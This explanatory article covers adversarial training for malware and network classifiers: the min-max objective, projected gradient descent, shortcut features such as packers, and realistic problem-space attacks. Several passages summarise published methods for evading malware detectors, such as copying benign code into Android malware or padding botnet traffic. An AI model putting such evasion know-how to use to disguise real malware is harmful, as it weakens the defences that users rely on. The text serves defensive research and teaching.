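# Adversarial training with realistic adversaries: hardening classifiers against evasion and spurious correlations

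## Classifiers, evasion attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or malicious or harmless for a program. Developers normally train it on examples they have collected. In adversarial training, they also attack the classifier by altering inputs to raise its error, then train it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. The method matured in image recognition, where researchers let the attack change any pixel by a small amount. Malware authors work under different limits, because they can change a program a great deal but it must still run and do its damage.

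### A malware detector and its training

A useful running example is a detector from the pipeline of a commercial antivirus product, studied in *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi et al., 2024). A sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) runs each program for 150 seconds and reports on its behaviour: the files it opened or deleted, the Windows registry keys it changed, the commands it executed and the system functions it looked up. The detector labels the program from a summary of this report, without reading the program's code. The training data were reports on 26,200 Windows programs, about two thirds of them malicious.

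Training means adjusting the detector's parameters, the internal numbers that turn a report into a prediction. A loss function puts a price on each prediction. With cross-entropy, a common choice, the price is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A malicious file that gets a probability of 0.9 for "malicious" costs about 0.1; one that gets 0.1 costs about 2.3. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ collected files:

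$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for the $i$-th file in the form the detector receives, $y_i$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. The objective gives equal weight to every collected file and excludes all others.

That is fine as long as the files that arrive after deployment resemble the collected ones. In statistical terms, both should be independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption can fail through drift, the change of data over time as new software appears and old malware dies out. It can also fail through an evasion attack, in which someone changes an input after training so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that methods for coping with drift do not solve this problem, because they do not allow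 the change in the data to depend on the classifier.

Deployed products have this weakness too. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the security of Gmail's malware classifier depended in part on a single neural network that an attacker could fool by changing a few bytes of a file. A fairly simple defence raised that network's robustness by 75%.

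The easiest feature for an attacker to change is often one that has little to do with malicious behaviour. Suppose that most of the malicious programs in the collection happen to write a file with the same name. The name then predicts the label, so a detector trained to minimise average loss may well use it. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the collected data without determining it, is called a spurious correlation or shortcut. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also use file names as an example. An attacker can easily change the name, but the detector can also fail without an attacker if next year's malware uses a different one.

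### Programs and their numerical representation

An attacker changes a program, and the detector classifies a vector of numbers computed from that program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects, such as programs, network flows or sentences, the problem space, and the set of vectors that the classifier works on the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ converts a program $z$ into its vector $x = \varphi(z)$.

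The distinction between altering a feature vector and altering the input itself hardly matters for images, since an altered grid of pixel values is itself an altered image, but it matters a lot for programs. An attacker can often compute which change to a program's feature vector would flip the label, but there is no general procedure for turning the changed vector back into a program, and there may be no such program. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

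*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic. A botnet detector receives the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. If a flow has 1,000 bytes over 10 connections, the third number has to be 100. An attack that lowers only that number to 90 may well fool the classifier, but no real traffic could have those three values.

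An attack is realistic when every output corresponds to a real object that still does what the attacker needs. For a long time, few researchers studied such attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues reported that more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning had appeared in the previous six years. Roughly 40 of them dealt with malware, and many of those considered attacks only in the feature space.

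### From spam filters to neural networks

Training with an opponent in mind predates the current generation of neural networks. Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains from every message that gets through but loses something with each change made to disguise it. The owner loses far more when the filter blocks a legitimate email than when it lets spam through. They worked out which disguise would get past a standard filter with the least loss to the spammer, using naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from individual words. They then built a second filter that takes this disguise into account.

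Dalvi and colleagues tested the standard and adversary-aware filters on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages. The standard filter missed 94 of the unaltered messages, and all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. This was close to a best case, because the adversary-aware filter faced the spammer it had been designed for, and each side knew everything about the other. Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that real attackers lack this perfect knowledge, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, and it never settled. The filter learned to associate the spammer's added words with spam, the spammer dropped them, and a round later they were useful to the spammer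 again.

The modern literature starts with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change too small for a person to notice. They named such inputs adversarial examples, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the effect. Other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, often misclassified the same altered image, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

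Szegedy and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits mixed with a regularly renewed pool of adversarial examples. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. The first reported benefit of adversarial training was therefore better accuracy on unaltered data. This training required a lot of computation because the attack solved a slow optimisation problem for each image.

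Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced that optimisation with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. They then trained on an equal mix of the loss on clean and attacked inputs, generating new attacks against the current version of the network throughout training. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise of the same size still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, so the benefit comes from choosing perturbations that increase the network's loss.

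That result was limited because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, later found that when the permitted change is large, a network can overfit to one-step attacks and have no robustness against an attack that takes several steps. They responded by first defining what a robust classifier should achieve, then deriving the training method from that definition.

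### The min-max objective

The goal that Mądry and colleagues set is easiest to read in two steps. First comes the worst loss $W$ that an attacker can cause on a single input:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training then looks for the parameters that keep this worst loss low on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ W(\theta, x, y)$$

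With the first formula put into the second, a minimum stands outside a maximum, hence the name min-max objective. The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. The label stays the same throughout, because a disguised malicious program is still malicious.
- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker makes, so $x+\delta$ is the altered input.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
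- $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss on the altered input, and $\max$ picks the permitted change that makes this loss as large as possible, which gives $W$.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the expected value over inputs and labels from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice it becomes an average over the training data.
- $\min_\theta$ asks for the parameters that make this expected worst-case loss as small as possible.

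Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can flip its label. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so its value depends mostly on how that set is chosen. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel move by at most a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. For the malware detector, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues instead defined a capability set, which lists the changes an attacker could make to a program as they appear in its report. The attacker may add entries to any category of the report and replace entries in every category except the system functions that the program looks up. The set excludes removals, which would require rewriting the source code.

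Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so training relies on an attack that comes close. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step method with a smaller step and a limit on the total change:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The input after $t$ steps is $x^t$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its sign, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. The experiments on small colour photographs used steps of 2 and a limit of 8. A pixel with an original value of 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, could therefore end anywhere between 92 and 108. The attack starts from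 a random point in that range, say 103. If the gradient is positive each time, the pixel goes to 105 and then to 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection puts it back at 108. All the other pixels move at the same time.

In each round of training, the program draws a small batch of examples and runs PGD on each of them against the current parameters. Using the original labels, it computes how the loss on the altered examples depends on the parameters, then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Because this update changes the classifier slightly, the program runs the attack from the start for the next batch.

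It is not obvious that adversarial training works, because each update treats the attack as fixed, although the worst-case attack changes as the classifier changes. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

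On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network labelled 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. After ordinary training, the same network got 99.2% of unaltered digits right but only 6.4% under the one-step attack. Colour photographs were harder. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% under PGD. They called this robustness "still far from satisfactory". Network size also mattered, and the smallest networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

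PGD cannot be applied directly to the malware detector because it makes small numerical changes, and a program cannot write a fraction of a file. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues kept the outer minimisation but replaced PGD with a reinforcement-learning agent that learns by trial and error which permitted edits to a report evade the detector.

### Three ways of training on attacked examples

Developers can fit attacked examples into training in several ways, and Dyrmishi and colleagues used a different one in each of their three experiments.

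In continuous adversarial training, the procedure Mądry and colleagues followed, the attack runs throughout training and always targets the current classifier. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained their botnet detector this way for ten epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. They estimate that this takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training. The figure is plausible because, with seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, while ordinary training takes one.

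A simpler method is to attack a finished classifier once, add the altered examples to the original data and train again on the enlarged set. This works for any kind of classifier, including those without gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues used it on a malware detector built from decision trees, starting the attack from 1,500 malicious files. With only one round, the altered examples exploit the old classifier, while a real attacker will target the new one. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues addressed this by repeating the attack and retraining several times.

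Adversarial fine-tuning saves computation by starting with ordinary training and switching to attacked examples later. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained their text classifiers for one epoch on clean sentences, then for four epochs on altered ones.

Recent work on malware still uses these methods. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that adding correctly labelled adversarial files to the training data consistently reduced evasion rates below the baseline classifier's, though many of its files evade only the less robust classifiers. In *REPLICANT* (2026), hardened malware detectors at first scored somewhat worse on ordinary data, and how broadly their robustness generalized depended on the attacker that supplied the training examples.

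### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Nearly all of these experiments use three measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier mislabels.

Suppose a detector receives 100 files, 50 malicious and 50 harmless. It labels 45 of the malicious files and 48 of the harmless ones correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. An attacker alters the 45 malicious files that the detector caught, and the detector labels 36 of the altered files harmless. The attack success rate is 36 out of 45, or 80%, and robust accuracy on those 45 files is 20%.

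The two add up to 100% when they refer to the same files, but researchers do not all count the same files. Someone who includes the five malicious files that the detector missed before the attack would report a robust accuracy of 9 out of 50, or 18%. Someone who also includes the harmless files, which no attacker has any reason to alter, could report 57 correct labels out of 100, or 57%, for the same detector under the same attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only malicious files that their detector had labelled correctly.

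All of these figures also depend on the attack and on how long it ran. An attack success rate of 0% means that one attacker, with one set of permitted changes and a limited number of attempts, found no input that evaded the classifier.

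## Why ordinary training leaves a classifier open to evasion and shortcuts

Ordinary training rewards any feature that lowers the average loss on the collected data. The objective has no term for how hard it would be for an attacker to change the feature, or for how long the feature will stay predictive. Evasion and shortcut failures both result from this omission.

### An example with two features

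Suppose a detector receives two numbers about each program. The label $y$ is +1 for malicious programs and −1 for harmless ones, and both are equally common. The core feature $c$ measures malicious behaviour and has mean $y$. The shortcut $s$, perhaps a score for familiar file names, has mean $2y$. Each number has independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The shortcut predicts the label better because the class means are four units apart on the shortcut and two units apart on the core feature.

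Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. The formula for the normal distribution gives the true log-odds that a program is malicious:

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)} = \frac{(c+1)^2-(c-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(s+2)^2-(s-2)^2}{2} = 2c+4s$$

The detector therefore labels a program malicious when $c+2s$ is above zero, so the shortcut gets twice the weight of the core feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the general form of this rule, which weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance when the noise is independent.

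For malicious programs, the score $c+2s$ has mean $1+2\cdot 2=5$ and variance $1+4=5$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. The score is above zero with probability $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)$, or 98.7%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. By symmetry, harmless programs score below zero with the same probability.

Now let the shortcut change while the core feature stays as it was. The noise is the same as before, so only the mean of the score moves:

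| Situation | Mean of $s$ for malicious programs | Mean of $c+2s$ | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)$ = 98.7% |
| Shortcut stops predicting | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | $\Phi(1/\sqrt5)$ = 67.3% |
| Attacker shifts the shortcut by 3 | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | $\Phi(-1/\sqrt5)$ = 32.7% |
| Shortcut's sign reverses | −2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | $\Phi(-3/\sqrt5)$ = 9.0% |

A detector that used only the core feature would get $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, in all four situations. Adversarial training against the shift of 3 would produce this detector, with no weight on the shortcut. Ordinary training uses the shortcut because it raises accuracy on the collected data from 84.1% to 98.7%. Even under the mildest change, in which the shortcut becomes pure noise, the ordinary detector falls well below 84.1% because it still gives the shortcut twice the weight of the core feature.

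### Predictive features that small changes can flip

With a file name it is easy to see what the attacker changed. With images it is not, and before 2019 many researchers put adversarial examples down to overfitting or to the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the attack acts on features that really do predict the label but that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. Leaving aside their exact thresholds, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

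$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

In the example above, the shortcut's average is 2 on the collected data and −1 under a shift of 3, so it is useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues point out that when training minimises ordinary loss, "no distinction exists" between robust and non-robust features.

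In one experiment, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They picked a target class at random for each training picture and ran PGD until an ordinarily trained network assigned the picture to that class. The permitted change was small, equivalent to shifting each colour value by about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255 if spread evenly over the picture. They then relabelled the picture with the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs.

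A new network trained only on these pictures labelled 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The attack's changes evidently contained features that real cats share, because changes that only exploited one network's quirks should not have helped the new network recognise real photographs.

The attack may also have added faint traces of the target class's visible features. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment deals with this better by using a fixed rule to choose the target, so that every picture of one class got the label of the next. Visible features then consistently matched the wrong class, and a network that relied on them would have mislabelled nearly every real picture. The new network still labelled 43.7% of them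 correctly. On larger photographs of nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the stricter one.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a training set without the brittle features. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for both. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Features that the network did not use came from the unrelated picture, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network. The attacks in the table limit the total change to a picture, measured as a Euclidean distance with colour values between 0 and 1.

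| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training on the right data thus made the classifier fairly robust, and the control rules out the rebuilding procedure as the reason. The classifier was still less robust than an adversarially trained one, especially against the larger attack. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to overfitting and partly to differences between rebuilt and real pictures.

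The same idea would explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

These results don't prove that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that they do. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that research groups that had doubted the results of Ilyas and colleagues ended up replicating and extending them.

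Later disagreement has been more about what the brittle features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to how Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness and proposes that a feature should count as truly useful only if it helps under several kinds of training. That distinction may well matter for a theory of vision, but it matters less to someone defending a classifier, because an ordinarily trained network uses these features whatever they are called. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. An account that places the whole problem inside the network would have to explain why the same kind of training produced a much more robust network when only the pictures changed.

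### Shortcuts that ordinary tests do not reveal

A shortcut can be visible to people, and it can fail without an attacker. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases from across machine learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and argued that they are symptoms of one problem. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

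They demonstrate this with a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data perfectly. One uses the shape, another counts white pixels (the moons are smaller), and the third uses the position. People intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data indicated this. A simple network learned the position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

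Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of their data that they set aside. The star and moon network would pass this test, and so would the two-feature detector, which would again be 98.7% accurate. Test data expose a shortcut only if they break the correlation it relies on. Geirhos and colleagues mention a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

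Collecting more data from the same sources does not help much, because large datasets contain systematic biases too. Deleting the offending feature can also fail. Amazon developed a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have fixed it, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Classifiers rely on shortcuts partly because of how they are trained. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, even if better evidence is available.

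### Malware detectors that learn to detect packing

The most thorough study of a shortcut in malware detection concerns packers, programs that compress or encrypt another program and restore it when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide code from antivirus products, and software companies use them to protect intellectual property. In one antivirus vendor's data, at least 75% of malicious files were packed, but so were up to 50% of harmless ones. Packing therefore only partly predicts whether a file is malicious.

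In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) studied how packing affects static detectors, which read a file without running it. They collected 50,724 Windows programs and labeled each as malicious or benign and as packed or unpacked. They then ran these programs through nine common packers and one of their own, producing another 341,444 files. From each file they extracted 56,543 features, such as short byte sequences, text strings and header fields. Most of their reported results come from a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

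A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs did well on new files of the same two kinds, wrongly flagging only 2.6% of the unpacked harmless programs. But it wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs.

A second experiment closely resembled the reversed shortcut in the two-feature example. Aghakhani and colleagues trained the classifier on harmless programs from four of the packers and malicious programs from the other five, then tested it with the packers swapped. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers. The classifier had learned which packer made a file and almost nothing about what the program did. Identifying the packer was by far the easier task, and a separate classifier built only for that was right more than 99.9% of the time.

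Commercial products had the same weakness. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and examined six that used machine learning on static features. Depending on the engine and the packer, these flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs as malicious. Such mistakes can spread to new detectors because many researchers take their training labels from VirusTotal. A detector trained on those labels can learn the same shortcut, and its mistakes would count as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

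Aghakhani and colleagues found that a static classifier can often tell packed harmless programs from packed malicious ones. When they trained one only on packed files, with harmless and malicious examples from the same packers, it wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless programs and missed about 11% of malicious ones. Packers leave some of the original file intact, and the classifier could use what was left. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the study as evidence that static models cannot tell the two apart.

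Better data removed the crudest shortcut, but the classifier then relied on features that were not much more closely related to malicious behaviour. The most important ones included the headers of a type of compressed archive that happened to be more common in the harmless programs. When Aghakhani and colleagues left each of the nine packers out of the training data in turn and tested on it, the classifier flagged 5% to 17% of harmless programs for six packers, and 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. The packer that produced the 83% rate strips out version information that the classifier had relied on. A classifier trained on all nine packers missed about 42% of the packed malware that the researchers had collected from real use.

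They then built a detector from a more balanced mix of files and attacked it by adding content typical of harmless programs, without affecting what the malware did. Of the 2,494 malicious files the detector had caught, 2,483 then got past it. Balancing the data had reduced false alarms, but it had not taught the detector to use features that are hard to change. The attack targeted only static features, and Aghakhani and colleagues expect that a detector trained on behaviour would require a more complex attack.

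### Spurious correlations in security research

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. They found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers and at least three of the ten mistakes in every paper. The 20% may be an undercount because, as Arp and colleagues observe, security researchers typically treat a trained model as a black box and so don't notice what it has learned.

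Arp and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector whose training data contain many attacks from one part of the internet. The detector may learn that range of addresses instead of what an attack looks like. Biased data collection is a common source of shortcuts, and they warn in particular against mixing data from incompatible sources. If the malicious files come from one archive and the harmless ones from another, anything that distinguishes the archives also predicts the label.

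They mainly recommend applying explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and comparing the result with what the detector is supposed to do. Someone has to write down that purpose beforehand, because a correlation that is spurious for one task can be legitimate for another. For example, a detector that flags programs because they are packed is using a spurious correlation if its task is to identify malware, but a legitimate one if its task is to select programs for closer analysis. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the ten pitfalls before designing an experiment.

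### Where evasion and shortcuts come apart

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe as widely accepted the principle that a lack of robustness comes largely from spurious correlations. File names and packers fit this principle well because they are easy to change and irrelevant to what a program does. Geirhos and colleagues are more careful, writing that adversarial examples can be seen "at least partly" as a result of shortcut learning. The qualification matters because how easily an attacker can change a feature is separate from whether the feature is relevant to the label.

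A shortcut can fail even if it is hard to attack. Suppose that most malware in the collection looks up an outdated system function because its authors used the same old toolkit. The capability set for the antivirus model gives the attacker no way to hide that lookup, so a detector that relies on it will withstand this attacker, but it will fail when malware authors move to a newer toolkit. The metal token in the X-ray scans is a similar case with no attacker.

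Conversely, a feature can be causally relevant and still open to attack. The speed at which a program encrypts a user's files is part of what makes it ransomware, but its author can slow the encryption down. Removing every spurious correlation from the training data would not fix this weakness.

Removing the shortcut could even make the detector more vulnerable to evasion. Suppose the attacker in the two-feature example can shift the core feature by 3 but cannot change the shortcut. The mean score for malicious programs falls from 5 to 2, and the detector is still right $\Phi(2/\sqrt5)$, or 81.4%, of the time. A detector that used only the core feature would be right just $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, of the time. The shortcut protects the detector here as long as the correlation lasts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) likewise found, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional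 Robustness*, that spurious correlations can improve robustness to attack.

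## What makes an attacker realistic

In the two-feature example, whether the shortcut ruined or protected the detector depended on whether the attacker could change the shortcut. Before adversarial training, a defender therefore has to decide what the attacker can change. For images, this can be as simple as limiting how much each pixel can change, but programs and network traffic need a longer description.

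### Four constraints on an attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that anyone designing an attack on real objects should state in advance:

- The available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code to an app but not removing any.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice both versions have to pass the same automated tests.
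- Plausibility means that the object looks normal to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically, and researchers have often asked human experts.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever happens to the object before classification. Compression may wipe out a faint change to an image, and a program analyser may delete code that never runs.

An attack can look realistic and still fail one of these requirements. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which added lines to the manifest of an Android app (the file that declares its permissions and components). The malware still worked, but a check for unused permissions could remove the added lines. Another attack, by Yang and colleagues, added and modified code within apps and broke most of them. A detector trained on the output of that attack is partly learning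 to withstand files that pose no threat.

### Why a feature vector is not yet an attack

The inverse feature-mapping problem arises because many programs can share one feature vector and many vectors match no program. With images, an attacker can avoid this problem by following the gradient from the network's output back to the pixels. An attacker can't do the same through a tool that extracts a list of permissions from an app, because the tool is not differentiable.

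Android detectors often represent an app as a long row of zeros and ones, each recording whether the app has a particular permission, system call or network address. As *REPLICANT* explains, changing a 0 to a 1 means adding the corresponding code or permission, while changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features an app has and labels the app malicious if the total is above zero:

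| Feature | Weight | Original malware | Planned vector | App the attacker can build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads contacts | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a settings screen | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows a map | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has location permission | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

If any change were possible, the attacker could delete the text-message feature and add a settings screen, for a total score of −1. But if the malware makes its money by sending text messages, deleting that feature would break it. The attacker therefore keeps the feature and plans to add a settings screen and a map, which would bring the total to −0.5. However, the map needs location permission, which counts towards "malicious", so the finished app scores 0.3 and the detector catches it.

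Pierazzi and colleagues call by-products like the location permission side-effect features. If $x$ is the original vector, $\delta$ the planned change and $\eta$ the side effects, the altered app has the vector

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $T$ is the sequence of transformations applied to the app $z$. Side effects can push the score in either direction, and the same piece of code can have different side effects in different apps. An attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance, so the search involves some trial and error.

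Pierazzi and colleagues proved two results relating changes in a feature vector to attacks on the real object. First, a real attack can succeed only if some permitted change to the vector flips the label, so a detector that withstands every permitted change is safe from every real attack under the same constraints. Second, a permitted change that flips the label guarantees a real attack if the attacker can produce every permitted vector exactly, with no side effects. Someone who can set each pixel of an image independently meets this condition, but a malware author generally doesn't.

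### Small changes and working malware

In image attacks, the limit on distance covers two of the four constraints, because a small enough change can't turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat and people won't notice it. Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that the same arithmetic applies to the bytes of a program, which have values from 0 to 255 like pixels, but that changing a single byte can stop the program from running.

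Large changes, however, can leave malware fully working. Pierazzi and colleagues showed how much this matters with two versions of Drebin, an Android malware detector that adds up feature weights much as in the table above. The hardened version, Sec-SVM, spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. Sec-SVM would be considerably safer if the number of changed features measured the attacker's effort.

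Their attack copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones without affecting what the malware did. They collected about 170,000 apps and attacked only malicious test apps that the detector had caught, 5,330 for the standard version and 4,108 for the hardened one, Sec-SVM. Every altered app that their tool produced evaded the detector it targeted, and altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Sec-SVM forced them to add more features, but the apps that evaded it still mostly resembled harmless apps in size and similar statistics. Measuring robustness by the number of changed features had overestimated how robust Sec-SVM was.

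The 100% success rate excludes apps that crashed the program-analysis tool, and the attackers knew everything about the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues checked only that the altered apps installed and started, although the attack's design should have kept the malicious behaviour intact. The amount of change still mattered a little in this setting, because an app that asks for too many permissions looks suspicious. So they allowed each piece of copied code to add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

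### Three levels of realism

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish attacks that change features freely, attacks that change them only within the rules of the domain, and attacks that change the object itself. The rules may fix some features, restrict others to whole numbers, or require a relationship between several of them. The table shows each kind of attack applied to the earlier botnet flow of 1,000 bytes over 10 connections.

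| Level | Altered flow | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Free changes to features | 1,000 bytes, 10 connections, average 90 | No traffic can have these values |
| Changes that obey the rules | 900 bytes, 10 connections, average 90 | Such traffic can exist, but the bot may need all 1,000 bytes |
| Changes to the traffic itself | The bot sends 200 bytes of padding: 1,200 bytes, 10 connections, average 120 | None, if the bot still does its job |

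*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reports that up to 82% of the examples produced by PGD violated rules inferred from network and phishing data. In one domain, moving the altered examples to the nearest values that obeyed the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy. An evaluation that ignores such rules can therefore make a detector look weaker than it is.

Attacks that obey these rules can still succeed. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes such attacks on network intrusion detectors. Examples made to fool one model also fooled other kinds of models trained on similar data, with success rates of up to 93% for one attack and 100% for another.

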